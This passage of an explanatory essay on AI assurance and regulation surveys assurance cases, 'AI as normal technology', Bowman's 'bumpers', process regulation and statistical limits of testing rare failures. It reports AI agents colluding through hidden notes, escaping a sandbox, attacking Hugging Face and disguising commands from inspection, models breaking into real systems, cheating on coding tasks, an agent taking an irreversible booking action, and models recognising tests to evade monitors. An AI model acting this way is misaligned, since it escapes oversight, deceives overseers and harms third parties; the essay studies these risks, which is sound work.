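The third would probably be the easiest to enforce. An inspector can check whether a monitor exists, and whether the model can switch it off, without understanding the neural network. The first puts much of the work on organisations like the clinic, which did not build the model and cannot see inside it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want developers to build in "hooks" where customers can attach their own checks to the software, and to give customers access to their assurance evidence.

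### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reach a similar position by thinking about misuse. *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) uses the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text of the email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the link or attachment, which the model never sees, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary emails too. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites are better able to stop the attack.

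Narayanan and Kapoor make this claim mainly about misuse, and they allow exceptions. For example, sexual abuse images of children are harmful however they are used, so it makes sense to train a model to refuse to produce them. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings. Given those exceptions, the two sides differ more in emphasis than in principle.

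The pair make their broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in 2025. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, and argue that people can stay in control without "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". Their methods come largely from existing engineering. For example, circuit breakers halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and "least privilege" gives each part only the access its task requires. The clinic applies least privilege by letting the model draft renewals but not send them.

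Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a badly misaligned system would ever get enough power to cause a catastrophe, because organisations give AI important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down long before it ran a factory. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is.

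*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, disputes both that control without alignment is enough and that governments can give a risk low priority because it is speculative. The paperclip argument works for a system that is clumsy from the start, but not for the kind MIRI fears, which behaves well only while the stakes are low and so would be given more responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem, and that developers have the advantage because they can examine the system's internals and use other AI to help. The size of that advantage depends on whether developers can interpret those internals.

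In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers can use a new capability without waiting for organisations to adopt it. They think restrictions on AI releases would delay the spread of similar models by at most a few months. They would rather make society more resilient, for instance by screening orders for synthetic biology more carefully and helping schools and hospitals find flaws in their own software. But this alternative to a safety breakthrough depends on government work, and they admit that the US government's record on it has been "underwhelming".

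### Bumpers

Samuel Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, takes misaligned AI much more seriously than Bloomfield and Rushby do, but he still does not want to wait for a theory. In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), he accepts that researchers are unlikely to understand alignment well enough before AI can do much of AI research. His plan, named after the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutters, is for developers to align AI as well as they can and concentrate on catching their mistakes.

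In this process, developers train a model to be helpful and honest, then audit it with many methods at once. If they find a warning sign, they look for the approximate cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. Once they find nothing more, they release the model gradually and keep monitoring it. If they keep failing in the same way, they change the plan and explain as best they can why alignment looks intractable. In an early example from Bowman, tests during the training of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 showed that the model was cheating on programming tasks, and changes to the training partly fixed this.

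Bowman doesn't consider any single method reliable enough, but thinks no model of roughly human-expert ability could get past half a dozen good ones. To do so, a model would have to plan harm without leaving a trace in its written reasoning or in the internal activity that researchers can read. It would also have to distinguish real opportunities to cause harm from staged ones.

The plan gives up on "highly-confident, principled arguments for safety", which is a large concession. Bloomfield and Rushby say an assurance case for a critical system should be so complete that no credible new information would overturn it, and a record of tests that found no problems would fall well short of that.

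Repetition also weakens the tests, because each round selects for models that pass, whether they are safe or merely good at passing. Suppose the tests catch 95% of dangerous models and pass every safe one. If half of all training attempts produce a safe model, about 5% of the models that pass will be dangerous. If only one attempt in ten does, about 31% will be. A developer that succeeds after a long run of failures should suspect that its attempts rarely produce safe models. Bowman recognises the problem and thinks that an excellent set of tests might remain reliable over thousands of rounds, while a developer with only two or three tests could, by bad luck, pass a dangerous model after a handful.

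Someone also has to act on the warnings. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, report that agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests began leaving notes for one another in May 2026, although they were supposed to work separately. An OpenAI team noticed some of this communication but did not see what it meant. The company began a broader investigation only on July 19, after roughly 700 agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

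Bowman expects the approach to start failing once AI reasons much better than people do, because it might evade the tests in ways no human tester could anticipate. Bowman hopes that by then, trustworthy AI systems with roughly human research ability will be helping to find better methods. Bumpers would therefore give people more time to look for a breakthrough, but might not remove the need for one.

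### If general intelligence is not remote

Bloomfield and Rushby dismissed the threat from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly everything, as "remote". They argued that AGI needs "real intelligence" and that current technology is a long way from it. They did not define real intelligence, and a year earlier they had conceded that AGI might come soon.

The claim looks much weaker in late 2026. Lu and Bengio report that the agents in OpenAI's tests reached the public internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the service that installed software packages for their isolated test environment. The agents also divided up tasks and found ways to make the record show one command when they had run another. A regulator has to deal with this behaviour whether or not it counts as real intelligence.

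Narayanan and Kapoor now hedge more. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defended the "normal technology" view "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, breaks the pattern. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they take that possibility seriously and plan to measure progress towards it. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents. Kapoor and his colleagues also note that AI has improved rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to check. With capabilities still rising this fast, a weakness in open-ended research is little reason to think general intelligence is remote.

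The clinic's safety case would still hold under this change of view, since even a far more capable model could do nothing there except fill in a form. Bloomfield and Rushby's fourth message to policymakers would not hold, however. In it they argue that existential threats, even improbable ones, call for "massive assurance", and they criticise regulators for relying on trivial tests. If the threat is not remote, this becomes an argument for refusing permission, because by their own account nobody can provide that much assurance for an opaque model. They suggest the response would have to come from outside the system, through "coordinated destructive resistance", but no regulator could approve a system on that basis. Bloomfield and Rushby's version of incremental assurance would therefore be of little use for the systems MIRI fears most.

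More capable AI also puts more strain on safeguards. The clinic's checker deals with mistakes, which are not deliberate attempts to exploit gaps in the rules. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to get past a nonexistent inspection of their records.

The model's behaviour matters too. A configuration error at Anthropic left test machines connected to the internet, and the company's models broke into real organisations' systems. One older model continued after inferring that its target was probably real, whereas a newer one stopped. The external safeguard had failed in both cases, and the difference was in the model. Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to "stop trying to align AI models" therefore goes too far, even if they are right that no critical system should depend on alignment alone.

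### A model with no single context

Assurance in context also seems to assume a known context, but Khlaaf objects that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses to assess. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) likewise treats generative AI as a poor target for regulation. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that this is difficult. A general-purpose model faces more demands than any one product built on it, so it ought to have stronger assurance, even though assurance is harder to provide. General rules don't solve this, because they depend on facts the model lacks. For example, a request to rewrite an essay may not reveal whether it comes from a non-native speaker or someone who is cheating.

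Their answer is to assure each use instead. That works for the clinic, but not for someone who wants to build a weapon, because that person won't write a safety case. For that risk, governments have to rely on the defences outside the model that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and on whatever safeguards the developer can build into the model.

Assurance in each context of use could also cover AI that has not yet reached any customer, like OpenAI's agents, because a laboratory is a context of use too. Lu and Bengio say that assurance can cover a model alone or an agent with its tools and controls, and that each assured system can become part of a larger one. A developer could therefore write a safety case for a particular model in a particular sealed test environment, listing hazards such as internet access and shared software.

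The hardest case is an agent that people use for whatever they like. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian who asked one whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so the agent removed the person at the front of the queue. The user told it to reverse this, and it could not. Nobody is going to write a safety case for gym bookings, but a regulator could instead require agents to ask before taking any action they cannot undo. That rule would not need a list of uses, though the agent would have to know which actions it cannot undo.

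## Views that reject the choice between the two

The views in this section all draw on both positions. A government could demand incremental assurance for today's AI and fund the new science that later systems may need. Some researchers would start instead with rules that produce information, and others doubt that tests can ever justify approving a neural network.

### Ordinary methods now, new science later

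The best support for the staged view is *The Singapore Consensus*, a set of research priorities that Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) drew up after a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries. Contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but also from MIRI and ControlAI, which want to ban superintelligence.

Much of the agenda, such as better tests, sturdier training and closer monitoring, would suit an incremental approach. But Song and colleagues also want methods that quantify the risk, as engineers do for jet engines and nuclear reactors. The most ambitious is formal verification, mathematical proof that a system, as modelled, meets a precise specification. They say such techniques cannot yet give strong assurance about frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose AI of the day, and they recommend further work. One idea is to extract what a network has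 learned and rewrite it as code that mathematicians can check. Some abilities would be lost in the process, just as a physicist can program a method for steering a rocket but not the method their own brain uses to recognise their mother.

A year later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) repeated this assessment almost word for word. It added that established evaluations cannot give high confidence about a model's worst-case risks, because the model's true worst behaviour may be worse than anything testers find. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) likewise states that developers cannot provide "robust, quantifiable assurances" that a system will avoid particular harmful behaviours, whereas systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability targets. Hinton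 and Russell advised on that report, as did Narayanan, and Kapoor helped to write it. The two camps therefore seem to disagree less about how weak present assurance is than about what to do in the meantime.

Bengio and colleagues also say in the 2026 consensus that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with techniques they already had, such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and monitoring. This supports the case for ordinary methods, since better science would do little for companies that don't apply existing techniques.

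A staged policy needs a boundary between its stages, but these documents do not define one because they do not discuss policy. Song and colleagues distinguish autonomy, generality and skill at a task, and argue that systems with all three are the hardest to control. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is very skilled but neither general nor autonomous. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would still pose a negligible risk of escaping human control, because it could only drive. A regulator could use this distinction to set the boundary, accepting ordinary assurance for any system that clearly lacks one of the three. But developers already sell agents that have all three to some degree, so the second stage may have begun before the science for it exists. The government would then face the original dispute over whether to make developers wait.

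### Rules that produce evidence

Some campaigners want proof of safety before anyone builds advanced AI, while many of their opponents want proof of danger before anyone regulates it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that a government that waits for strong evidence of danger may never get it. AI companies hold much of the evidence and have little reason to share it. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on the decisions that led its Bing Chat to threaten some users in February 2023. Lawyers advise companies against putting safety worries in writing, because an opposing lawyer might use them in court. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986.

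Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Thin evidence can be a good reason to delay a ban, but it is also a good reason to require labels. Casper and colleagues propose 15 process rules for AI, including requirements that developers register their frontier models, let outsiders assess the risks, report serious incidents and monitor how people use their products.

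Monitoring might have helped with one recent harm, because the evidence was public but no one had the job of looking for it. Bengio and colleagues describe research on posts to a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which found that talk of emotional dependence rose sharply almost six months before journalists reported the problem.

Casper and colleagues support their case with historical examples. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was "too uncertain to justify drastic action". Casper and colleagues print these remarks, with the topics blanked out, next to a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed an AI safety bill in California, and ask readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco,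 who came to see the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The comparison with the tobacco industry is effective, but similar wording doesn't make the claims equally wrong. By 1965 researchers had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and the industry was disputing it. There is no comparable evidence yet for the most extreme AI risks. The parallel is therefore a good reason not to rely on companies for evidence, but it gives little reason to think that the danger is real. Early research on climate and the ozone layer is a closer match, because scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and their predictions led people to look for it.

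Casper and colleagues also quote Narayanan and Kapoor, who think it is "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of a disaster from AGI because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. This is a strong objection to banning a technology because of an estimated 10% or 90% chance of extinction, but a weak one to process rules, which don't depend on an estimate. In an article with 16 other researchers, Narayanan asked for a high standard of evidence only for policies that are "highly committal". Casper and colleagues could accept much of that position, though they complain that five of the article's authors did not disclose ties to industry.

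Process rules can also produce worthless paperwork, as happened with the Nimrod safety case. Casper and colleagues hope to prevent this by letting outsiders see the documents. Courts, for instance, could compare a company's safety records with those of its competitors.

### Keeping options open

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend many of the same rules for a different reason. They expect that governments will eventually have to regulate very powerful AI, and worry that officials will not know how. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate later. Governments would hire experts, test models, require reports, protect whistleblowers and help companies guard their models against theft. Winter and Bullock argue that if AI might change society as much as the industrial revolution did, even a 5% chance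 that the money helps justifies spending it.

Winter and Bullock oppose both a ban and a licensing system that requires proof of safety, mainly because governments are bad at predicting technology. The personal computer made a 1992 US law on home audio taping mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. The California AI bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had a leading model, and the final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would therefore let an agency update such definitions. They also favor if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified event happens, such as a model showing a dangerous ability.

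An if-then rule is only as reliable as the test that triggers it, and the Singapore documents warn that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Letting developers continue also removes some options, because no government can recall a model once a company has published it for anyone to download. MIRI would say much the same about building a superintelligence.

Winter and Bullock reply that authoritarian states would keep developing frontier AI despite a ban, and that a treaty against it has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. The first objection is relevant to whether a ban would work, but the second does not show that a ban would be unwise, and campaigners are trying to change the politics. Winter and Bullock accept that tougher rules could become necessary if dire risks appear, so their strategy relies on those risks becoming visible while governments can still act.

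### Does testing need a causal theory?

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue that tests of modern AI do not give regulators useful information, or not in the way regulators need. Almost everyone discussed so far has assumed that tests are useful to regulators. The group, based at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, includes computer scientists and legal scholars.

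Their argument begins with crash tests. A regulator crashes a few cars to learn about many crashes that nobody will observe. The regulator can generalise because of a causal theory, which here includes Newton's second law:

*F = m × a*

The force on a car equals its mass times its acceleration. A car that hits a wall at a lower speed decelerates less, so the force is smaller. A car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should therefore also protect them at 30. Drug dosing uses a simpler rule, the patient's weight times a fixed amount per kilogram. If the drug works safely in patients of a certain weight, doctors can expect similar results in others of that weight.

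Stanovsky and colleagues say that deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks, has no such theory. In training, a network can pick up any pattern that happens to predict the right answer. They imagine a regulator who tests a talking toy with six requests, some dangerous and some safe. The toy refuses to help build a bomb and agrees to explain how to put up a tent. It passes every item, but all the dangerous requests happened to contain the word "help", and the toy may have learned only to refuse requests with that word. If so, a child who says "provide instructions for building a bomb" would get them. Real networks have learned similar shortcuts. One kind tended to answer "yes" to any question that contained "Do you see a". The group concludes that a regulator cannot use any benchmark, however large, to predict how a network will behave on new inputs.

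The argument is weak where it assumes that only a causal theory can connect a test to later performance, because random sampling can do so too. If researchers pick 1,000 people at random from everyone who will take a drug, and 20 of them get a rash, then about 2% of the others will probably get one too, even if nobody knows the cause. Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that drug trials rely on representative samples and that approved drugs have side effects nobody can explain. They answer that regulators still use the best theory available, for instance to decide which patients to include.

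That answer is partly right. Trial patients are volunteers rather than a random sample, so doctors need some biology to judge whether the results will carry over. But that knowledge is much less exact than Newton's law. Even with cars, Newton's law does not show that an airbag will inflate correctly at 30 km/h, so engineers have to test it. Stanovsky and colleagues also discuss thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. By their account, the FDA responded by demanding more rigorous trials and stricter safety tests, rather than suspending approvals until someone could explain how drugs harm a fetus.

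Sampling can work for AI as well. The prescription clinic can learn a lot from a trial run on randomly chosen past requests, because next month's requests will look much the same. The toymaker could collect what children say to the toy in supervised trials, and a large enough collection would probably include dangerous requests without the word "help". Stanovsky and colleagues object that developers keep adjusting a model until it passes, which fits it to the quirks of the test. This is a real problem when developers reuse a test, but a regulator can largely avoid it by drawing a fresh sample once the model is final.

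Their objection is much stronger when future inputs will not resemble the sample. Attackers search for the rare input that a random sample would miss, and people keep finding new uses for a general-purpose agent. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, whereas a patient's liver works the same way inside and outside a clinical trial. For such systems, a regulator would need either some theory of how networks generalise or protection that does not depend on the network.

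Stanovsky and colleagues would sort uses of AI into two tiers. Where a malfunction could be grave, as in medical devices or border control, a person would have to oversee every suggestion the AI makes, however well it scores on tests. Where the risk is acceptable, as in games and spam filters, the product would carry a warning label like those on cigarettes. In effect, they would regulate AI according to how it is used, but want a breakthrough before it acts alone in the first tier.

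The clinic would probably fall into the stricter tier, so a staff member would have to approve every renewal, even if the clinic's automatic checker caught more errors than a tired doctor. Like Bloomfield and Rushby, Stanovsky and colleagues worry that the human could become a "rubber stamp", and they call for research on how to prevent this. The clinic has no causal theory of doctors either, so it would have to test them on a sample of cases to find out how many errors they catch.

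### The facts in dispute

The choice among these policies depends heavily on how far test results generalize. If they carry over from the laboratory to real use, and from weaker models to stronger ones, governments can rely on incremental assurance for nearly everything. If results carry over only where inputs are stable and nobody is trying to beat the test, the clinic's system could pass but a frontier agent could not. MIRI's case for prohibition holds only if tests on today's models reveal little about a superintelligence.

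People also disagree about whether proof is attainable. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) presents mathematical arguments that no method can certify every safe general AI, never certify an unsafe one, and always finish in a practical amount of time. If a government banned superintelligence until someone could guarantee its safety in that sense, the ban would be permanent. But engineers could still choose a design they can check, because these limits apply to methods that must work for all possible systems. Stanovsky and colleagues point out that it is intractable to prove that a large language model will begin every sentence with a capital letter, whatever the input. Yet a few lines of ordinary code could capitalise each sentence before the user sees it. Bloomfield and Rushby's approach works to the extent that safety can be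 enforced in a similar way, and MIRI thinks that for superintelligence it cannot.

Finally, rules that gather evidence and strategies that keep options open work best when failures are small enough to survive and visible enough to report, so that people can learn from them. A clinic that sends out a wrong renewal can usually correct it and improve the checker. If people lost control of a superintelligence, they might not be able to correct the failure or improve the safeguards.

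## How much testing can show about rare failures

Even if test results carry over perfectly to real use, the number of tests limits what they can show. A system that passes 1,000 tests in a row may never fail, or it may fail once in every 2,000 uses, since a system with that failure rate would pass 1,000 tests in a row more often than not. Statisticians can calculate how high the failure rate could plausibly be.

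### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability *p*, and a failure on one trial makes failure on the next neither more nor less likely. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is then

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

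*p ≈ 3/n*

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. If it were any higher, 300 trials would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a safety test in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini model never showed a particular misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. The true rate could still be about one in 930. At that rate, a system used a million times a day would fail more than 1,000 times daily.

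| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials needed without a failure | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| A clinic sends out at most one wrong renewal in 10,000 | 30,000 renewals | 60 days at 500 a day |
| A chatbot gives a certain dangerous answer at most once in 10 million requests | 30 million requests | Under an hour, at a billion requests a day |
| A driverless car kills people no more often than US drivers do | 275 million miles | 12.5 years for 100 cars that never stop, at 25 miles an hour |
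| An aircraft system fails catastrophically at most once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | About 340,000 years on one unit |

Kalra and Paddock calculated the driving figure in 2016 from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A company can collect those miles on public roads only after its cars are allowed there. The chatbot's developer has a similar problem, because the quickest way to get 30 million realistic requests is to release the model. Every answer also has to be checked.

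The clinic's target is within reach, but even a good system would probably make an error during the test. A system that gets one renewal in 20,000 wrong has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 without an error. The clinic would do better to run a longer test that allows for an error or two. With one error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 4.7/*n*, so the clinic would need about 47,000 renewals to meet its target.

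### Two warnings from 1993

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that the aviation target is less extravagant than it sounds. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, a system that just met the target would have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years, and every aircraft has many such systems. They also note that the target excluded software faults, an exemption they considered unreasonable.

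The same year, two NASA researchers published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993). These papers were early statements of the limit but not the first, and Butler and Finelli quote previous warnings. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of more than a million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

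Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait by fixing bugs as they appeared and projecting the improvement forward. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing tends to reveal common faults first, so later fixes remove rarer faults. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

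Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much engineers' prior knowledge of a system can add to the evidence from testing. If the engineers start with no information and the system runs for *t* hours without failing, it has an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. To conclude from a clean 1,000-hour test that the system would probably last a million hours, they would have to believe it almost as firmly before the test.

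The builder's track record could justify some of that belief. If a company's method has succeeded on all *n* previous projects, the estimated chance that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves a one-in-12 chance that the method will fail on the next project. Adding a good record to a clean test helps, but not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

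Software can still be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. But engineers knew this from the record of many copies in use, and a regulator has to decide before such a record exists. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, a safety standard used in many industries, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, though it also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

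### Where the assumptions fail for AI

The rule of three applies only if the test inputs resemble real ones, nobody is trying to cause a failure, and the system stays the same. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI.

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) concentrates on the first. Developers usually test a network on examples set aside from its training data, so the test inputs resemble the training inputs more closely than real ones will. Even on these favourable tests, the best image classifiers of 2020 misclassified more than one image in 100. One of the laxest aviation standards allows one failure per 1,000 hours, which at ten images a second is about one error in 36 million images. AI has improved greatly since then, but better scores on these tests still do not show how often a system will fail on inputs unlike its training data.

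Lohn tested five networks on 1,000 photographs after blurring them, darkening them, adding noise or covering parts of them. Accuracy mostly fell gradually as the damage increased. Covering many small patches, as falling snow would, reduced accuracy more than covering one large patch of the same total area. A gradual decline helps testers because they can measure how steep it is, but they would still have to estimate how often and how far real inputs depart from the training data.

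A language model's behavior can change much more abruptly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI reword 309 harmful requests in ordinary ways, 25 times each. For one request, which asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 model had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and a 19% chance with the worst rewording. Finding no harmful answers when testing one wording is therefore weak evidence that a model will respond safely to another.

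People who want a harmful answer can also keep asking. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when they took one answer to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when they took 10,000. A failure rate that looks tolerable when a user asks once may be too high when someone automates repeated attempts.

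Littlewood and Strigini warn that fixing a system can introduce a new fault, and that nobody can put a limit on how bad that fault will be. Strictly, the count of clean trials goes back to zero after every change, and the rule of three cannot show that the old results still apply.

The rule also holds only if testers notice every failure. If they miss half, the upper limit doubles to 6/*n*. Angell and colleagues relied on AI judges and concede that a capable misaligned system might hide its harmful behaviour from those judges. There are also no trials of the situation MIRI fears most, in which a system has a real opportunity to seize control.

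### Layers that fail together

Testing each safeguard separately looks like a way around the limit. In the prescription system, modest tests of the model (one error in 200 drafts) and the checker (one miss in 100) support a combined rate of one wrong renewal in 20,000, which would take 60,000 clean renewals to show directly. But the correct formula is

*P(both fail) = P(model errs) × P(checker misses the error, given that the model erred)*

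The checker may miss more than one in 100 of the errors the model actually makes. Suppose 5% of patients have messy records, and the checker misses one in five errors on those and none on the others. Engineers who plant errors in randomly chosen records will find that it misses one in 100. But the model may also be more likely to make errors on messy records. If all its errors occur there, the checker will miss one in five of them, and the risk rises to 1/200 × 1/5, or one in 1,000. The clinic would then send out a wrong renewal every two days instead of every 40.

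The clinic could discover this quite easily by studying the model's real errors instead of planted ones. In a trial run of 10,000 drafts, the checker would miss about ten of the 50 or so errors, but the engineers expected it to miss one at most. Shared weaknesses are much harder to detect when both layers rarely fail.

Software engineers have had separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping that the versions would not fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

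A system's estimated chance of failure can depend heavily on the assumption that its versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that vote on each output, run once a second and each fail once in a million runs. The system has about a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour if the versions fail independently, but the chance could be as high as one in 100 if they do not. Engineers cannot test for independence at that level, because if two versions fail together once in ten million hours, 100 years of testing will probably not show it.

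Many AI safety plans rely on defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that one failure alone does not cause harm. The danger is common-cause failure, in which several layers fail at once for the same reason. Bowman's "bumpers", for example, depend on half a dozen ways to detect a misaligned model. If each of six tests independently missed one dangerous model in ten, only one dangerous model in a million would pass all six. But if one dangerous model in 100 can recognise every test and behave well during it, at least one in 100 will pass, however many tests of the same kind are added.

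Recent work at OpenAI suggests how AI safeguards could come to share a weakness. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used one GPT-5 model to grade the behaviour of others in the GPT-5 series, both before and after release. If the grader has a blind spot, it will undercount the same misbehaviour both times, and the forecast will appear to match reality. Williams and colleagues also warn that detecting deception often depends on models revealing their intentions in written reasoning, which future models might not do. A monitor and an audit that both rely on this reasoning would then fail together. This is a reason to want layers that work in different ways, such as Bloomfield and Rushby's conventional guards, although the messy records show that even rule-based software and a language model can fail on the same case.

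### Forecasting failures from smaller samples

Several research groups have tried to estimate how often rare failures occur without running enough trials to observe them. A failure can be rare because a model only occasionally answers a particular request badly, or because the requests that provoke bad answers are rare. Researchers have made more progress on the first kind.

The main technique is importance sampling. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, collect its answers, and correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each such answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate failure rates of about one in 10,000, while ordinary testing with the same number of samples would usually find no failures.

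*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability of much rarer events, down to one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million on GPT-2, a small and very old model, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true rate, on average. Each estimate took 128 samples, after the researchers had trained an altered model. They chose simple events whose true probabilities they could establish independently.

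Reichherzer and colleagues tested whether safety training had made a failure rarer. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write a line of code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. Running the model 2,000 times before the training and 2,000 times after it would typically produce no failures, which was too little evidence to tell whether the training had worked. Counting failures directly took a few hundred thousand runs to answer the question. To use fewer runs, they pushed the model in the opposite direction from the training until failures became common, measured the failure rate there, and extrapolated back to the rate without the push. With about 1,000 labelled runs per estimate, 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements, at rates down to about one in 100,000. Pernice and Aranguri used a similar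 method in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*.

These results weaken the pessimism of 1993, which applied mainly to engineers who could only run a program and count its failures. With access to a language model's internals, researchers can calculate the exact probability of every answer they sample, which gives them far more information than a count. But they have to specify the failure in advance, and the altered model has to fail in the same ways as the original. Reichherzer and colleagues found that importance sampling estimates were sometimes far off for longer code, which can fail in several ways. Most of this work also used small models and short answers, whereas a frontier agent may take hundreds of actions.

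Rare requests are harder to deal with. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), researchers mostly from Anthropic estimated how likely each request in a test set was to produce a dangerous answer, even if it had not yet done so. They converted each probability *p* into a score, *s* = −log(−log *p*). Among the riskiest requests, the scores roughly followed a straight line:

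*log(share of requests that score above s) ≈ a × s + b*

The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest scores and extended it. To forecast the worst of 90,000 requests, for example, they looked up the score that one request in 90,000 should exceed.

They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. As a stand-in for harm, they mostly used the probability of one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all settings, 72% were that close, and about a third of all forecasts were too low. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they might lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The forecasts also assume that real requests come from the same source as the test requests and that attackers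 do not adapt.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that forecasts can fail even without an attacker. If one request in 100 million is of an especially dangerous type, a test set of a million will probably contain none, but ten billion real requests will include about 100. The line then describes only the ordinary requests. They used Jones and colleagues' method on real prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all 11 models tested.

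Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures become easier to forecast. In their main experiments, this cut the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60. But when they left out a safeguard, one model became more predictable partly by becoming more dangerous. Its highest chance of leaking a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

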